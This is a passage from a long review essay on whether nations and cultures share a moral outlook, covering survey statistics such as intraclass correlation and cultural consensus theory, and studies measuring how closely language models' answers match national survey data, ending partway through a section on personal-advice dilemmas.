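Bengalis share a language, a literature and many customs. They live mainly in Bangladesh, where most are Muslim, and in the Indian state of West Bengal, where most are Hindu. No organisation includes them all, and it is not even clear who counts as Bengali. A state can check its register of citizens and a church its baptismal records, but no record establishes whether the London-born daughter of Bengali parents is Bengali if she speaks only English. A list of typical traits would not help much either. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) explains that anthropologists largely gave up such lists and now study culture as meanings that people create and dispute in everyday life.

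Bengalis also have no procedure for settling what their culture holds, even on a question as simple as the date of the Bengali new year. Bangladesh's official calendar fixes it on 14 April, while people in West Bengal follow an older calendar and usually celebrate on 15 April. Each date is correct under its own calendar, but nobody has the authority to decide which is correct for Bengali culture. The same is true of harder questions, such as what Bengalis think about divorce.

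Many people claim to speak for a culture, including politicians, clerics, novelists and the leaders of community associations. When two people claim to speak for a company, we can find out whom the board appointed. A culture has no board, so outsiders tend to rely on whoever is prominent or easy to reach. AlKhamissi and colleagues find a version of this mistake in tests of language models, where the test designers treat individual annotators (the people who label the data) as representatives of their cultures.

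### Ethnic groups as actors

News reports often describe ethnic groups as acting, as when "the Serbs" attack or "the Hutus" take revenge. The sociologist Rogers Brubaker calls this habit of thought groupism, which he defines in the article "Ethnicity without Groups" as the tendency to treat ethnic groups, races and nations as uniform, clearly bounded units and as the main actors in social conflict. His later book of the same title, *Ethnicity without Groups* (2004), criticises scholars as well as journalists for it. The actors in most of these conflicts are organisations, such as ministries, parties, militias and newspapers, which claim to act for a group but may not have its support. In the Romanian city of Cluj, for example, a nationalist mayor spent the 1990s provoking the Hungarian minority, but most Romanian and Hungarian residents took little part in the conflict.

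The campaign for the Bengali language in what was then East Pakistan can be explained by the actions of particular people and groups, although it might seem to be a counterexample in which a culture defended itself. Adding Bengali culture as a further actor would explain nothing more. In February 1952 students in Dhaka protested against the government's plan to make Urdu the only national language, and the police shot several people dead. The evening before, an organising committee of several parties had voted to obey a ban on public gatherings, but the students defied both the committee and the ban. Bengalis across the border in India had no part in the decision. The culture still has to be part of the explanation, because the students were willing to risk their lives for the language.

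### Cultures and territory

The anthropologists Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson argued in *Beyond "Culture"* (1992) against letting each state stand for the culture within its borders, which might seem a way to avoid these difficulties. They object to the assumption that each country has its own culture, so that a visitor to India finds Indian culture and a visitor to Thailand finds Thai culture. This assumption leaves out people who live along borders, migrants who keep up ties with two places, and the differences among people who live in the same place. Bengali culture, for example, extends across an international border, and Bangladesh is also home to the Chakma and other peoples with their own languages and customs.

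Gupta and Ferguson also argue that connections between places, including conquest and trade, help to produce the cultural differences we observe. They reject the view that cultures begin as separate units and only later come into contact. The two dates for the Bengali new year support their argument. The dates differ because the partition of India in 1947 put Bengalis under two governments, one of which later reformed the calendar. Since the difference is a result of the border, it would be a mistake to treat it as a difference between two ancient cultures that justifies having a border.

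### Influence without agency

Cultures can be real and have effects without being agents. Brubaker suggests studying how ethnicity works through the categories people use, their habits of thought and the routines of organisations. A hospital in Dhaka may let relatives decide about a patient's treatment because its forms have a space for the head of the family's name, its doctors learned to consult him, and the relatives would be offended if nobody did. The culture affects what happens to the patient in each of these ways, and it could do so for generations. But it does not have the goal of giving families authority and, unlike the hospital, it could not adopt a new rule if the old one began to harm patients.

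A language influences behavior in the same way a culture does. English grammar leads speakers to put adjectives before nouns, and we can predict this order in millions of sentences, although English has no beliefs or aims. So a culture doesn't pass Dennett's test for agency just because we can use it to predict how people will act. Its members may still share a moral outlook, which surveys can test.

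### When a government speaks for a culture

In 1993 Asian governments met in Bangkok to prepare for a United Nations conference on human rights. They declared that human rights are universal but that the world should bear in mind "national and regional particularities" and different cultural backgrounds. More than a hundred non-governmental organisations from the region had met there shortly before, and their declaration rejected any cultural practice that violates human rights, including women's rights.

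Someone who wanted to respect Asian cultures but consulted only the governments would have missed this disagreement and seen the campaigners as outsiders in their own cultures. Citizens could not vote some of those governments out, so those governments' signatures were especially weak evidence of what their citizens thought. Consulting only governments repeats the fault in Hegel's theory of the state. It also rewards repression, because a government that silences its critics removes the evidence that anyone disagrees with its account of the culture.

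The following year Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that East Asian societies place the family and social order above individual freedom. The South Korean politician Kim Dae-jung replied there that Asia had its own democratic traditions. He cited the ancient Chinese philosopher Mencius, who held that the people may overthrow a ruler who governs badly. A South Korean military court had sentenced Kim to death in 1980, and he became the country's president in 1998. Treating the South Korean government's position as that of Korean culture would imply that the culture had reversed itself in eighteen years.

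## Do the members of a nation or culture share a worldview?

The most direct way to learn what South Koreans or Bengalis consider wrong is to ask a large number of them. The World Values Survey does this in dozens of countries. Its interviewers ask, for example, whether divorce can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). If a nation has a moral outlook of its own, its members should answer similarly to one another and differently from people elsewhere.

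### Variation between and within countries

The usual measure of this is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all variation in a trait that lies between groups and not within them:

intraclass correlation = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries).

The variance between countries measures how far apart the national averages are, and the variance within countries measures how far people are from their own country's average. The result is 0 if all countries have the same average, and 1 if countries differ but everyone in each country gives the same answer.

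Suppose the answers about divorce have a variance of 0.5 between countries and 4.5 within them. The intraclass correlation is then 0.5/5, or 0.10. A typical country's average is about 0.7 points from the world average (the square root of 0.5), and a typical person is about 2.1 points from her own country's average (the square root of 4.5).

If we pick one person at random from a country 0.7 points above the world average and another from a country 0.7 points below it, the first person's answer will be 1.4 points higher on average. The difference has a standard deviation of 3 (the square root of 4.5 + 4.5). If the answers follow a bell curve, a guess that the person from the higher country gave the higher answer will be right with probability Φ(1.4/3), or about 68 per cent, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its middle.

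The intraclass correlation is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much people agree. It would still be 0.10 if the variance were 0.05 between countries and 0.45 within them, but then most people in the world would be within a point of one another. A low figure can mean that people everywhere agree, or that people in every country disagree to about the same degree.

### Values and moral opinions

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, looked at how far people in different countries agree about which values matter most. Values here are abstract guiding principles, such as security, achievement or helping others. They used three sets of data:

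- a survey of 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- a questionnaire that 42,359 people answered in representative samples from 19 European countries
- World Values Survey answers from 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries.

*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that country explained on average only 2 to 12 per cent of the variation in values between individuals. It also reports more agreement than disagreement across countries, and the conclusion that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. For two countries as far apart as those in the divorce example, a person from the higher-scoring country would outscore a person from the other 58 per cent of the time if country explained 2 per cent of the variation, and 70 per cent of the time if it explained 12 per cent.

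Values such as autonomy, relationships and competence were important to people nearly everywhere, so the small differences between countries on these values do reflect worldwide agreement. Being devout was an exception, with differences between countries accounting for about 25 per cent of the variation in how important people found it. Fischer and Schwartz thought that only conformity values, such as obedience and self-discipline, seemed promising as measures of a culture's shared meanings.

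In *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) later examined which areas of life differ most between countries. They used data from 147,260 people in 88 countries, but their main results come from 87,882 of them in 59 countries, because the full set contains many more Europeans and fewer questions. They calculated an intraclass correlation for each of 243 questions and averaged the results by topic. The last column of the table applies the calculation from the divorce example to each topic, so its values are approximate.

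| Topic | Share of variation between countries | How often a person from the higher of two countries outscores one from the lower |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 83% |
| Religion | 26% | 80% |
| Migration | 17% | 74% |
| Corruption | 17% | 74% |
| Economy | 13% | 71% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 67% |

Even on sexuality, more than two thirds of the variation was within countries, and no topic varied more between countries than within them. The importance of family hardly varied between countries. The ranking of topics was almost the same when the researchers grouped people by town, region or broad cultural zone instead of country. The ranking changed more when they added the extra European data (the two sets of results correlated at .60), so these percentages partly depend on which countries a survey covers.

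Palikot and colleagues suggest three explanations for the ranking. Older parts of human life, such as religion, have had longer to diverge. More influences may shape some topics than others. And evolution may leave little room for variation in some matters, since no child survives without care. They thought of these explanations after seeing the results, and admit that none fits every result. For example, the age of a topic does not explain why people in different countries want similar qualities in their children.

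Countries differ little in their values but a lot in their views on sex. Hanel, Maio and colleagues offer a likely reason, which is that people can hold the same value but associate different behaviour with it. They asked 630 people at universities in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered, and the typical examples differed between the countries. In a second study, 677 participants could match examples to the right values even when only people in another country had thought of them. The researchers also cite evidence that Turkish people value equality as much as other Europeans do, but support equality between men and women less strongly. Two nations can therefore agree on a principle and still disagree about what it requires. A survey of abstract values would miss this disagreement, which matters for questions such as whether a wife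 needs her husband's permission to take a job.

Another way to compare countries is to measure how much their people's answers overlap. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) did this for 22 social variables in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, and argue that researchers neglect similarities because they look for differences. In an example from Science Trends' *People from different countries age groups and with different formal education level*, about 3,500 British and Polish people rated the importance of security. A standard analysis would report a "highly significant" difference, but 86 per cent of the British answers had a matching Polish answer. "Significant" means only that chance is unlikely to have produced the difference, and in a large sample even a small difference can meet that standard. If the answers follow bell curves of equal width, an overlap of 86 per cent means that a randomly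 chosen person from the higher-scoring country would outscore one from the other about 60 per cent of the time.

### Why national averages are reliable

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend nations as cultural units in *On "Nationology"*. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so we should not judge it by how well it predicts individuals. We should look instead at averages, which remove the random variation between people, an effect they call the "miracle of aggregation". They compare a national culture to a gravitational field, in which individuals are scattered around a centre that still pulls on all of them.

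The arithmetic supports part of this argument. If we survey *n* people in each country, the reliability of the national averages (the share of their variation that reflects real differences between countries) is

variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries / *n*).

With the variances from the divorce example, the reliability of a national average is .10 with one person per country, .69 with 20 people and .99 with 1,000. With 1,000 people in each country, the 1.4-point gap between the two national averages is about 15 times its standard error, so we can be practically certain that it is real. But if we picked one person at random from each country, their scores would still be in the opposite order to the averages almost a third of the time. This is because a larger survey reduces the error in the averages but not the differences among people within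 a country.

Akaliyski and colleagues also averaged people's answers by town and region, and found that nations accounted for most of the variation between these local averages. Averaging alone produces some of this effect. Suppose the variance is 0.5 between countries, 0.1 between towns in the same country and 4.4 between people in the same town, so that countries account for 10 per cent of the total. Averaging 100 people in each town shrinks the variation between people to 0.044, which raises the countries' share to 0.5/0.644, or 78 per cent. But if towns in the same country differed as much as countries do, the share after averaging would be only about half. The finding is therefore good evidence that towns in the same country tend to resemble one another.

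Their strongest evidence for nations is a comparison with other ways of grouping people. Once they knew someone's nation, her ethnic group, language, religion or social position explained very little more of the variation. This makes nations look like better units than most alternatives. However, measures of explained variation give little weight to small minorities. Suppose a minority makes up 1 per cent of a country and its average is 3 points away from the majority's. That difference is more than twice the gap between the two countries in the divorce example, but it adds only about 0.09 to the variance within the country (0.01 × 0.99 × 3²), or 2 per cent of 4.5. A group like the Chakma in Bangladesh could have a very different outlook from the majority while hardly affecting such a calculation.

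Researchers can also use people's values to define the groups. *Endogenous Partitions* describes an algorithm that sorts people into two groups by their answers to about 200 questions, using surveys from 81 countries. Religious identity often set the groups apart, especially in the United States, but in general the groups did not clearly match people's identities. Census categories are therefore often a poor starting point for finding people with a common moral outlook.

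The differences between guesses about an ox's weight are all error, but only some of the variation in a survey comes from errors such as misreading questions or answering carelessly. If one Polish woman thinks divorce is wrong and her sister doesn't, averaging their answers discards a real disagreement.

### The ecological fallacy

A reliable national average makes it easy to commit the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about groups. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. In the 1930 American census, immigrants were less literate than other Americans, but states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates because immigrants tended to settle where literacy was high. Someone who saw only the state figures might have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more literate.

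Claims about national character can involve the same mistake. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede gave countries scores for traits such as individualism, based on a survey of IBM employees. McSweeney (2013), in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw*, points out that, by Hofstede's own account, nationality explained only 4.2 per cent of the variation in the data. He also cites a review of studies of individualism in which country explained 1.2 per cent of the variation between people. A manager who treats a new colleague from Japan as a collectivist because of Japan's score is therefore relying on very weak evidence about that colleague.

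Akaliyski and colleagues can accept this because their claim is about nations, not individuals. But the average may misdescribe the nation too. Suppose half of a country's people rate tradition at 6 and novelty at 2, while the other half do the reverse. Both averages are 4, which suggests that people care moderately and equally about the two, but nobody in the country does. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) make this objection in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*. They say that averaging assumes a "fictitious" average person, and argue that it would be legitimate only if people in the same country had similar patterns of values.

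Witte and colleagues instead describe a country by how common different value rankings are among its people. They start from Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten kinds of value in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Someone who ranks stimulation first should also rank pleasure and independence highly, and put tradition, conformity and security last. Witte and colleagues work out an ideal ranking for each of the ten types and assign each person to the type whose ranking correlates most strongly with their own. Anyone whose highest correlation is below .50 goes into an eleventh, unclassified group. Two countries are similar if the types are equally common in both. In the divided country above, this method would find a large group of traditionalists and a large group of novelty-seekers, which describes the country much better than two averages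 of 4.

### Measurement invariance

All these comparisons assume that a question works in the same way in every country. Researchers call this measurement invariance. Suppose a survey measures how much people value tradition. A simple model of a person's answer to one question is

answer = τ + λ × (how much she values tradition) + error.

Here λ is how strongly the answer depends on the value, and τ is the answer we would expect from someone at the zero point of the underlying scale. Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance:

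- Configural invariance means that the same questions go together in each country. It fails if, for example, a question about religious customs measures tradition in one country and national pride in another.
- Metric invariance means that λ is also the same, so researchers can compare how strongly the value is related to other things, such as age or voting.
- Scalar invariance means that τ is the same as well. Without it, researchers cannot safely compare national averages.

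If people in two countries value tradition equally, but politeness leads everyone in one country to answer half a point higher, a survey will show a half-point difference in values that does not exist. A larger sample would not help, because averaging does not remove an error that everyone in the country shares.

*Bringing Values Back In* tested configural and metric invariance for the European Social Survey's 21 questions about values, using answers from representative samples in 20 countries in 2002 and 2003. *Testing the Equivalence of Values in Europe with the New PVQ-RR Scale* (2014) calls the results of such tests "partly disappointing". Researchers could compare how values relate to other attitudes, but had more trouble showing that average levels were comparable. This is a problem for any ranking of countries by their values, including one based on the very reliable averages of Akaliyski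 and colleagues.

A lack of invariance can also hide differences between countries. If people judge how obedient they are by comparing themselves with their neighbours, those in a very obedient country may give themselves only middling scores. Critics could use this reference-group effect to explain why countries seem so alike. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out both this effect and differences in how people use rating scales as explanations for their results.

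### Culture as a system behind institutions

In 2014 Schwartz proposed that these findings count only against the idea that a culture is a set of values its members share. By that definition, the people of most countries have little culture in common. Schwartz argued that culture is instead a normative system outside the individual, which underlies and justifies a society's institutions. Witte and colleagues quote him as calling it a "latent, hypothetical construct" that we can only infer from its manifestations.

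For example, one society's schools may reward original answers, its courts may let adults marry without their parents' consent, and its firms may promote people who challenge their managers. These practices make sense if the society's norms favour personal independence. A father there who prizes obedience still has to deal with them. Schwartz's theory contrasts independence with embeddedness in a group, equality with hierarchy, and harmony with mastery of the world. Its account of a culture's values is non-summative, since a norm can govern a society in which many people privately reject it, but the theory doesn't require the culture to act.

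Schwartz nevertheless measures this system by averaging people's personal values. He reasons that people who live under the same institutions adapt to them, so the institutions shift everyone's values in a common direction, while other influences on individuals cancel out in the average. This makes the theory hard to test, because the evidence for the hidden system comes from the same survey that prompted doubts about whether a shared culture exists. The averages could just as well reflect common levels of wealth or schooling.

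A better test would measure the norms separately from personal values. Coders who haven't seen any survey results could rate how far a country's textbooks, family laws and advertisements favour independence. If Schwartz is right, these ratings should agree with one another within each country. They should also predict behaviour, such as whether people marry against their parents' wishes, better than personal values alone do. If a country's schools, courts and firms favoured conflicting values, this would count against a single system behind them. Researchers would need to agree in advance that it counts, because otherwise a defender could always say that the institution that doesn't fit is not a true expression of the culture, much as Hegel could dismiss dissenting citizens.

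Divided populations offer another test. Palikot and colleagues mention North and South Korea, and the two towns called Nogales on either side of the US-Mexico border. If people with a common history come to differ after living under different institutions, the institutions probably had some influence. But a border also separates rich from poor, and researchers cannot survey North Koreans freely.

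A study of young married men in Saudi Arabia, published in 2020, gives some direct evidence for Schwartz's distinction between norms and personal values. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues found that most of the men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, those men became more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Their mistaken belief that other men disapproved had affected their behaviour. This suggests that a norm can depend on a mistake about what other people think, and can weaken when people learn the truth.

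### Cultural consensus theory

In 1986, A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists use to test whether people know a common set of answers, even when nobody has written the answers down. Suppose an anthropologist asks villagers whether each of 30 illnesses is contagious. She has no answer key, because she wants to know what the village believes rather than what doctors believe. She can use the theory to infer the key from the agreement among the villagers' answers.

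It assumes that there is one shared key and that people answer independently. Each person has a competence, *D*, which is the probability that she knows the shared answer to a question. When she doesn't know it, she guesses. On a yes-no question, two people with competences *D*₁ and *D*₂ both know the answer with probability *D*₁*D*₂, and then they must match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. The probability of a match is therefore

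*D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/2.

If both have a competence of 0.7, they match 74.5 per cent of the time (0.49 + 0.51/2). Two people who only guessed would match 50 per cent of the time, so the theory corrects for guessing by doubling the match rate and subtracting one. Here that gives 2 × 0.745 − 1 = 0.49, the product of the two competences.

With three people, we can work out each person's competence separately. Suppose the corrected agreement is 0.56 between Asha and Bina, 0.42 between Asha and Chitra, and 0.48 between Bina and Chitra. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives the square of Asha's competence, 0.49, so her competence is 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.8 for Bina and 0.6 for Chitra. The anthropologist can estimate the key by giving more weight to the answers of more competent people.

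With many people, a factor analysis does the same job. If everyone draws on the same key, a single factor should account for most of the pattern of who agrees with whom. A common rule of thumb is that the first factor should be about three times as large as the second. A smaller ratio may mean that the village contains two groups with different keys, such as midwives and herbalists, or that it has no common key.

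An intraclass correlation compares countries, but researchers can apply consensus theory to a single population. They can therefore find strong agreement in a village even if neighbouring villages share the same views. To show that an answer key is specific to one nation, they would have to test whether people from several nations fit a single key when analysed together.

A villager who has studied medicine and rejects the local beliefs will also get a low "competence" score if she answers with her own opinions, even though she knows those beliefs well. For moral questions, it therefore matters whether interviewers ask "Is divorce wrong?" or "Do people here consider divorce wrong?" Answers to the first question show whether people share an opinion, while answers to the second show whether they know a common norm, which would be a way to test Schwartz's theory. People in a society could agree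 on the answer to the second question but not the first.

### Consensus among people and language models

In August 2026 Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to people and language models. They took answers to the World Values Survey from ten countries and divided the questions into 12 topics. They then had ten models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen, answer the same questions as if from each country. Six wordings of the instructions gave 60 sets of model answers per country. (All ten models are older than the leading models of late 2026.)

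Pothugunta and Lalor used the correlation between each pair of respondents' answers, rather than matches corrected for guessing, because most of the survey's questions offer more than two answers. They measured the strength of a consensus by how much of the variation the first factor explained. They analysed people and models separately and compared the resulting answer keys.

| Topic and type of country | Questions on which the two keys matched | Strength of the models' consensus compared with people's |
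|---|---|---|
| Religious values, multicultural | 100% | 17 points stronger |
| Religious values, single-culture | 80% | 18 points stronger |
| Science and technology, multicultural | 36% | 20 points stronger |
| Science and technology, single-culture | 48% | 15 points stronger |
| Happiness and well-being, multicultural | 44% | 3 points weaker |
| Happiness and well-being, single-culture | 36% | 31 points weaker |

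On religion, the models' answers matched people's typical answers, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another, but their answers mostly differed from people's. On happiness in single-culture countries, the models' answers didn't match people's, and the models didn't agree with one another to a comparable degree. A model can therefore reproduce a country's average opinion and still misrepresent how much its people disagree. Some extra agreement among the models is unsurprising, however, because several came from the same developers and each answered six times.

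When Pothugunta and Lalor analysed people and models together, people had the highest average competence on five topics, including happiness, migration and social trust. On some other topics, a model scored higher than the average person. Competence measures closeness to the consensus, so a model that always gives the most typical answer will outscore most people, who have some unusual opinions. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that the model understood the country better than its citizens did.

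The labels "single-culture" and "multicultural" refer to ethnic diversity. The single-culture countries are Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, and the multicultural ones are Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States. The two groups did not reliably differ on any topic in how well the models' key matched the people's. The relative strength of the models' and the people's consensus clearly differed between the groups only on happiness. With five countries in each group, the study could have missed smaller differences. Ethnic diversity is also a poor guide to moral agreement, since a country with one ethnic group can be deeply divided over religion or the role of women.

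The survey mostly asks people for their own opinions, so the human keys describe typical opinions rather than the norms people believe their society holds. If a Greek respondent says that religion matters little to her, her answers match the Greek key less closely, although she may know exactly what her neighbours expect of her at Easter.

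## How are AI models fitted to national and cultural values, and how well does it work?

Nobody can ask Greece what it values. Developers who want a language model to follow Greek values therefore rely on what a sample of Greeks have told interviewers, or on which of several replies they preferred. The work has four steps:

1. Choose a population, most often the residents of a country.
2. Collect evidence of its values. This can be an existing survey, such as the World Values Survey, or new data in which members of the population rate a model's replies.
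3. Change how the model answers. The cheap way is a prompt, an instruction such as "answer as someone from Greece would". The expensive way is to train the model further on the evidence, so that it gives such answers without the instruction.
4. Put questions to the model that the population has also answered, and measure how close the two sets of answers are.

Many studies skip the third step and measure which populations a model resembles by default.

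### GlobalOpinionQA, the early template

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, set the pattern for the comparison. Working at the AI company Anthropic, they compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. For each question, it gives the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. The researchers recorded the probability that one of Anthropic's models gave to each option, and calculated the model's similarity to a country as

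*S* = (1/*n*) Σ Sim(*P*ₘ, *P*꜀).

Here *P*ₘ is the model's probabilities for a question, *P*꜀ is the country's shares, and the sum runs over the *n* questions. Sim is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A model scores higher when it reproduces a country's disagreements as well as its most common answer. If a country splits evenly on a yes-no question, a model that gives each answer half the time scores 1, while a model that always answers yes scores about 0.44 (using logarithms to base 2).

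By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most like those of people who speak these languages. Asking how someone from a particular country would respond brought the answers closer to that country's, but they sometimes relied on stereotypes. For example, about 31 per cent of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, and 42 per cent called it acceptable. When Durmus and colleagues asked the model to answer as a Russian would, it gave "unacceptable" a probability of 74 per cent and "acceptable" only 0.5 per cent.

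Governments and companies differ in how they choose the values a model should reflect. China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values", so the target is the state's declared values rather than residents' survey answers. Anthropic did not target any single nation with the model in this study. It used feedback mainly from North Americans, along with written principles, some of which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The model still resembled some nations much more than others.

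### Which people do models resemble by default?

Most comparisons group people only by country, although surveys also record income, education and religion. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (August 2026) used this information for 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel who answered the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. They put 47 of the survey's questions on values and opinions to ten versions of commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They asked each question 20 times in English and used each model's most common answer. For the main analysis, they left out eight questions that at least one model would not answer.

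Each person then received an alignment score with each model. For one question, the score is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options,

and the person's overall score is the average across questions. If someone answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6.

Average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, but they are a poor way to rank the models. A model that always picks the middle of a five-point scale never scores below 0.6, whatever the person thinks. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest average, was one of two models that tended to answer in the middle. Comparisons between groups of people are more informative.

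| Groups compared (better-matched group first) | Difference in average alignment score |
|---|---|
| People in Sweden and in Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

A difference of 0.09 is equivalent to just under half a point on every five-point question. The models generally matched people better who were richer, more educated, less religious or more interested in politics. Scores were highest in Scandinavia and central Europe and lowest in some Balkan and Baltic countries.

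The differences between countries hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of social characteristics. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0249 to 0.0241. So Sweden probably doesn't do well only because more of its people are educated and secular.

They also tested how well country and social characteristics predict an individual's score. Country alone explained between 7.3 per cent (for Mistral Large) and 27.8 per cent (for Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation between people. For every model, this was about as much as, or more than, all 15 social characteristics explained together. Country and social characteristics combined explained the most, between 27.8 per cent (for DeepSeek V4) and 42.8 per cent (for Claude Opus 4.7), which still left more than half of the variation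 unexplained.

These percentages describe how closely people match a model, not how much their values differ, so they are not intraclass correlations. Suppose a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, one person answers 1 and another answers 5. Both score 0.6, although they disagree completely. If all the Swedes answered 1 and all the Bulgarians answered 5, country would explain none of the variation in scores.

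The result also depends on what counts as a value. The full set of questions covers topics such as adoption by same-sex couples, climate change and trust in the United Nations. When the researchers used only the survey's 21 questions on basic values, based on Schwartz's theory, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, and less than the social characteristics did. Claude Opus 4.6 was the clear exception, with country still explaining far more than social characteristics. This general pattern fits the evidence that nations differ less in their abstract values than in their views on particular issues.

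In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) reviewed 57 papers on language technology and culture and found that 36 per cent used nationality to mark the boundaries between cultures. In 28 per cent, the researchers admitted that their stand-in for culture was too coarse to capture differences within a group. The European results suggest that nationality is useful but incomplete information. The link between social characteristics and alignment was much the same across Europe, so a developer who moved a model towards Bulgaria's average answers might still leave it closer to rich Bulgarians than to poor ones.

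### Does naming a country help?

The European study tested models without adapting them to a country. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (July 2026), Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues tested whether prompts can move a model's answers towards the values of a particular country. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in seven languages, covering 13 countries, and worded the request in four ways. In one version, the local language was the only cue to the country. In the others, the user mentioned being from the country, told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer.

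The researchers measured each answer's distance from the country's survey results on a scale from 0 to 1. For the models' unprompted answers in English, this distance was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much closer each wording brought the answers to the survey results. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

| Model | Local language only | User mentions the country | Model answers as a local | Model predicts a local's answer |
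|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked better than role-play in three of the four models, but even the best results closed only about a fifth of the gap. Part of the gap is impossible to close in this test, because it compares a single answer from the model with the range of answers people in a country give. If half of them say yes and half say no, either answer is 0.5 away from the country's results, so a model could predict that split perfectly and still appear misaligned.

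Answers improved most on religion. They improved little or not at all on trust in institutions and some questions about democracy, which depend on a country's recent politics. Jordan, Egypt, India and China were among the countries where prompts helped most, while Britain, Canada and the United States gained little. With Qwen, asking for a prediction made the answers for those three countries worse. The models seem to encode roughly how religious Jordanians are, but not the finer differences between the British and Canadians.

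Wedgwood and colleagues tested models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi. Asking for a prediction of respondents' views improved none of them as much as it improved GPT-5.4 or Gemini. The Arabic model's predictions were further from Arab respondents' views than its unprompted English answers were. But all three models were small, so the comparison doesn't show whether local training would help a large one.

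*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), an earlier test of six broad cultural dimensions, found a different failure from the Russian stereotype. The models gave different countries similar profiles, near the middle of almost every scale. Such a model will appear well aligned with any country that is average, so the study also took into account how far a model's profile for a country departed from the global average.

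### Unstable answers

All these tests rely on a model having something like an opinion to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned this by changing the form of survey questions while keeping their meaning, for example by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. With five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the answers often moved by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A trivial change of format could therefore shift a model's answers by more than countries typically differ.

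They also re-examined a report that GPT-4o values the lives of some nationalities above others. GPT-4o ranked them when asked to compare lives in pairs of countries without a neutral option. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time, so the ranking was at least partly a result of how the question was asked.

Khan and colleagues were just as sceptical about extending results from a few topics to a whole culture. They grouped countries by one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions and checked whether the groups matched those based on all six. The match was close to chance for both the human survey data and the answers models gave on behalf of countries. A model that fits Japan on individualism may therefore fit it badly on attitudes to hierarchy.

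Their attempts to steer models also worked poorly. Even with an automatically optimised prompt, the models' answers were on average almost twice as far from the countries' answers as those were from one another. This comparison probably overstates the failure, because GlobalOpinionQA contains only national totals, and national averages are closer together than individual answers are.

Some newer models still give inconsistent answers. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77 per cent of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15 per cent. Wightman and colleagues used identical wording each time they repeated a question, so their results could still depend on the wording.

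### The advice models give

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for advice about their parents or their marriage than to ask it to fill in a survey. In April 2026, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ten such personal dilemmas. In one, a student wants to leave a degree that her parents went into debt to pay for. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. The supposed users came from ten countries. Two other language models rated each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the study compared these ratings with figures from the World Values Survey.

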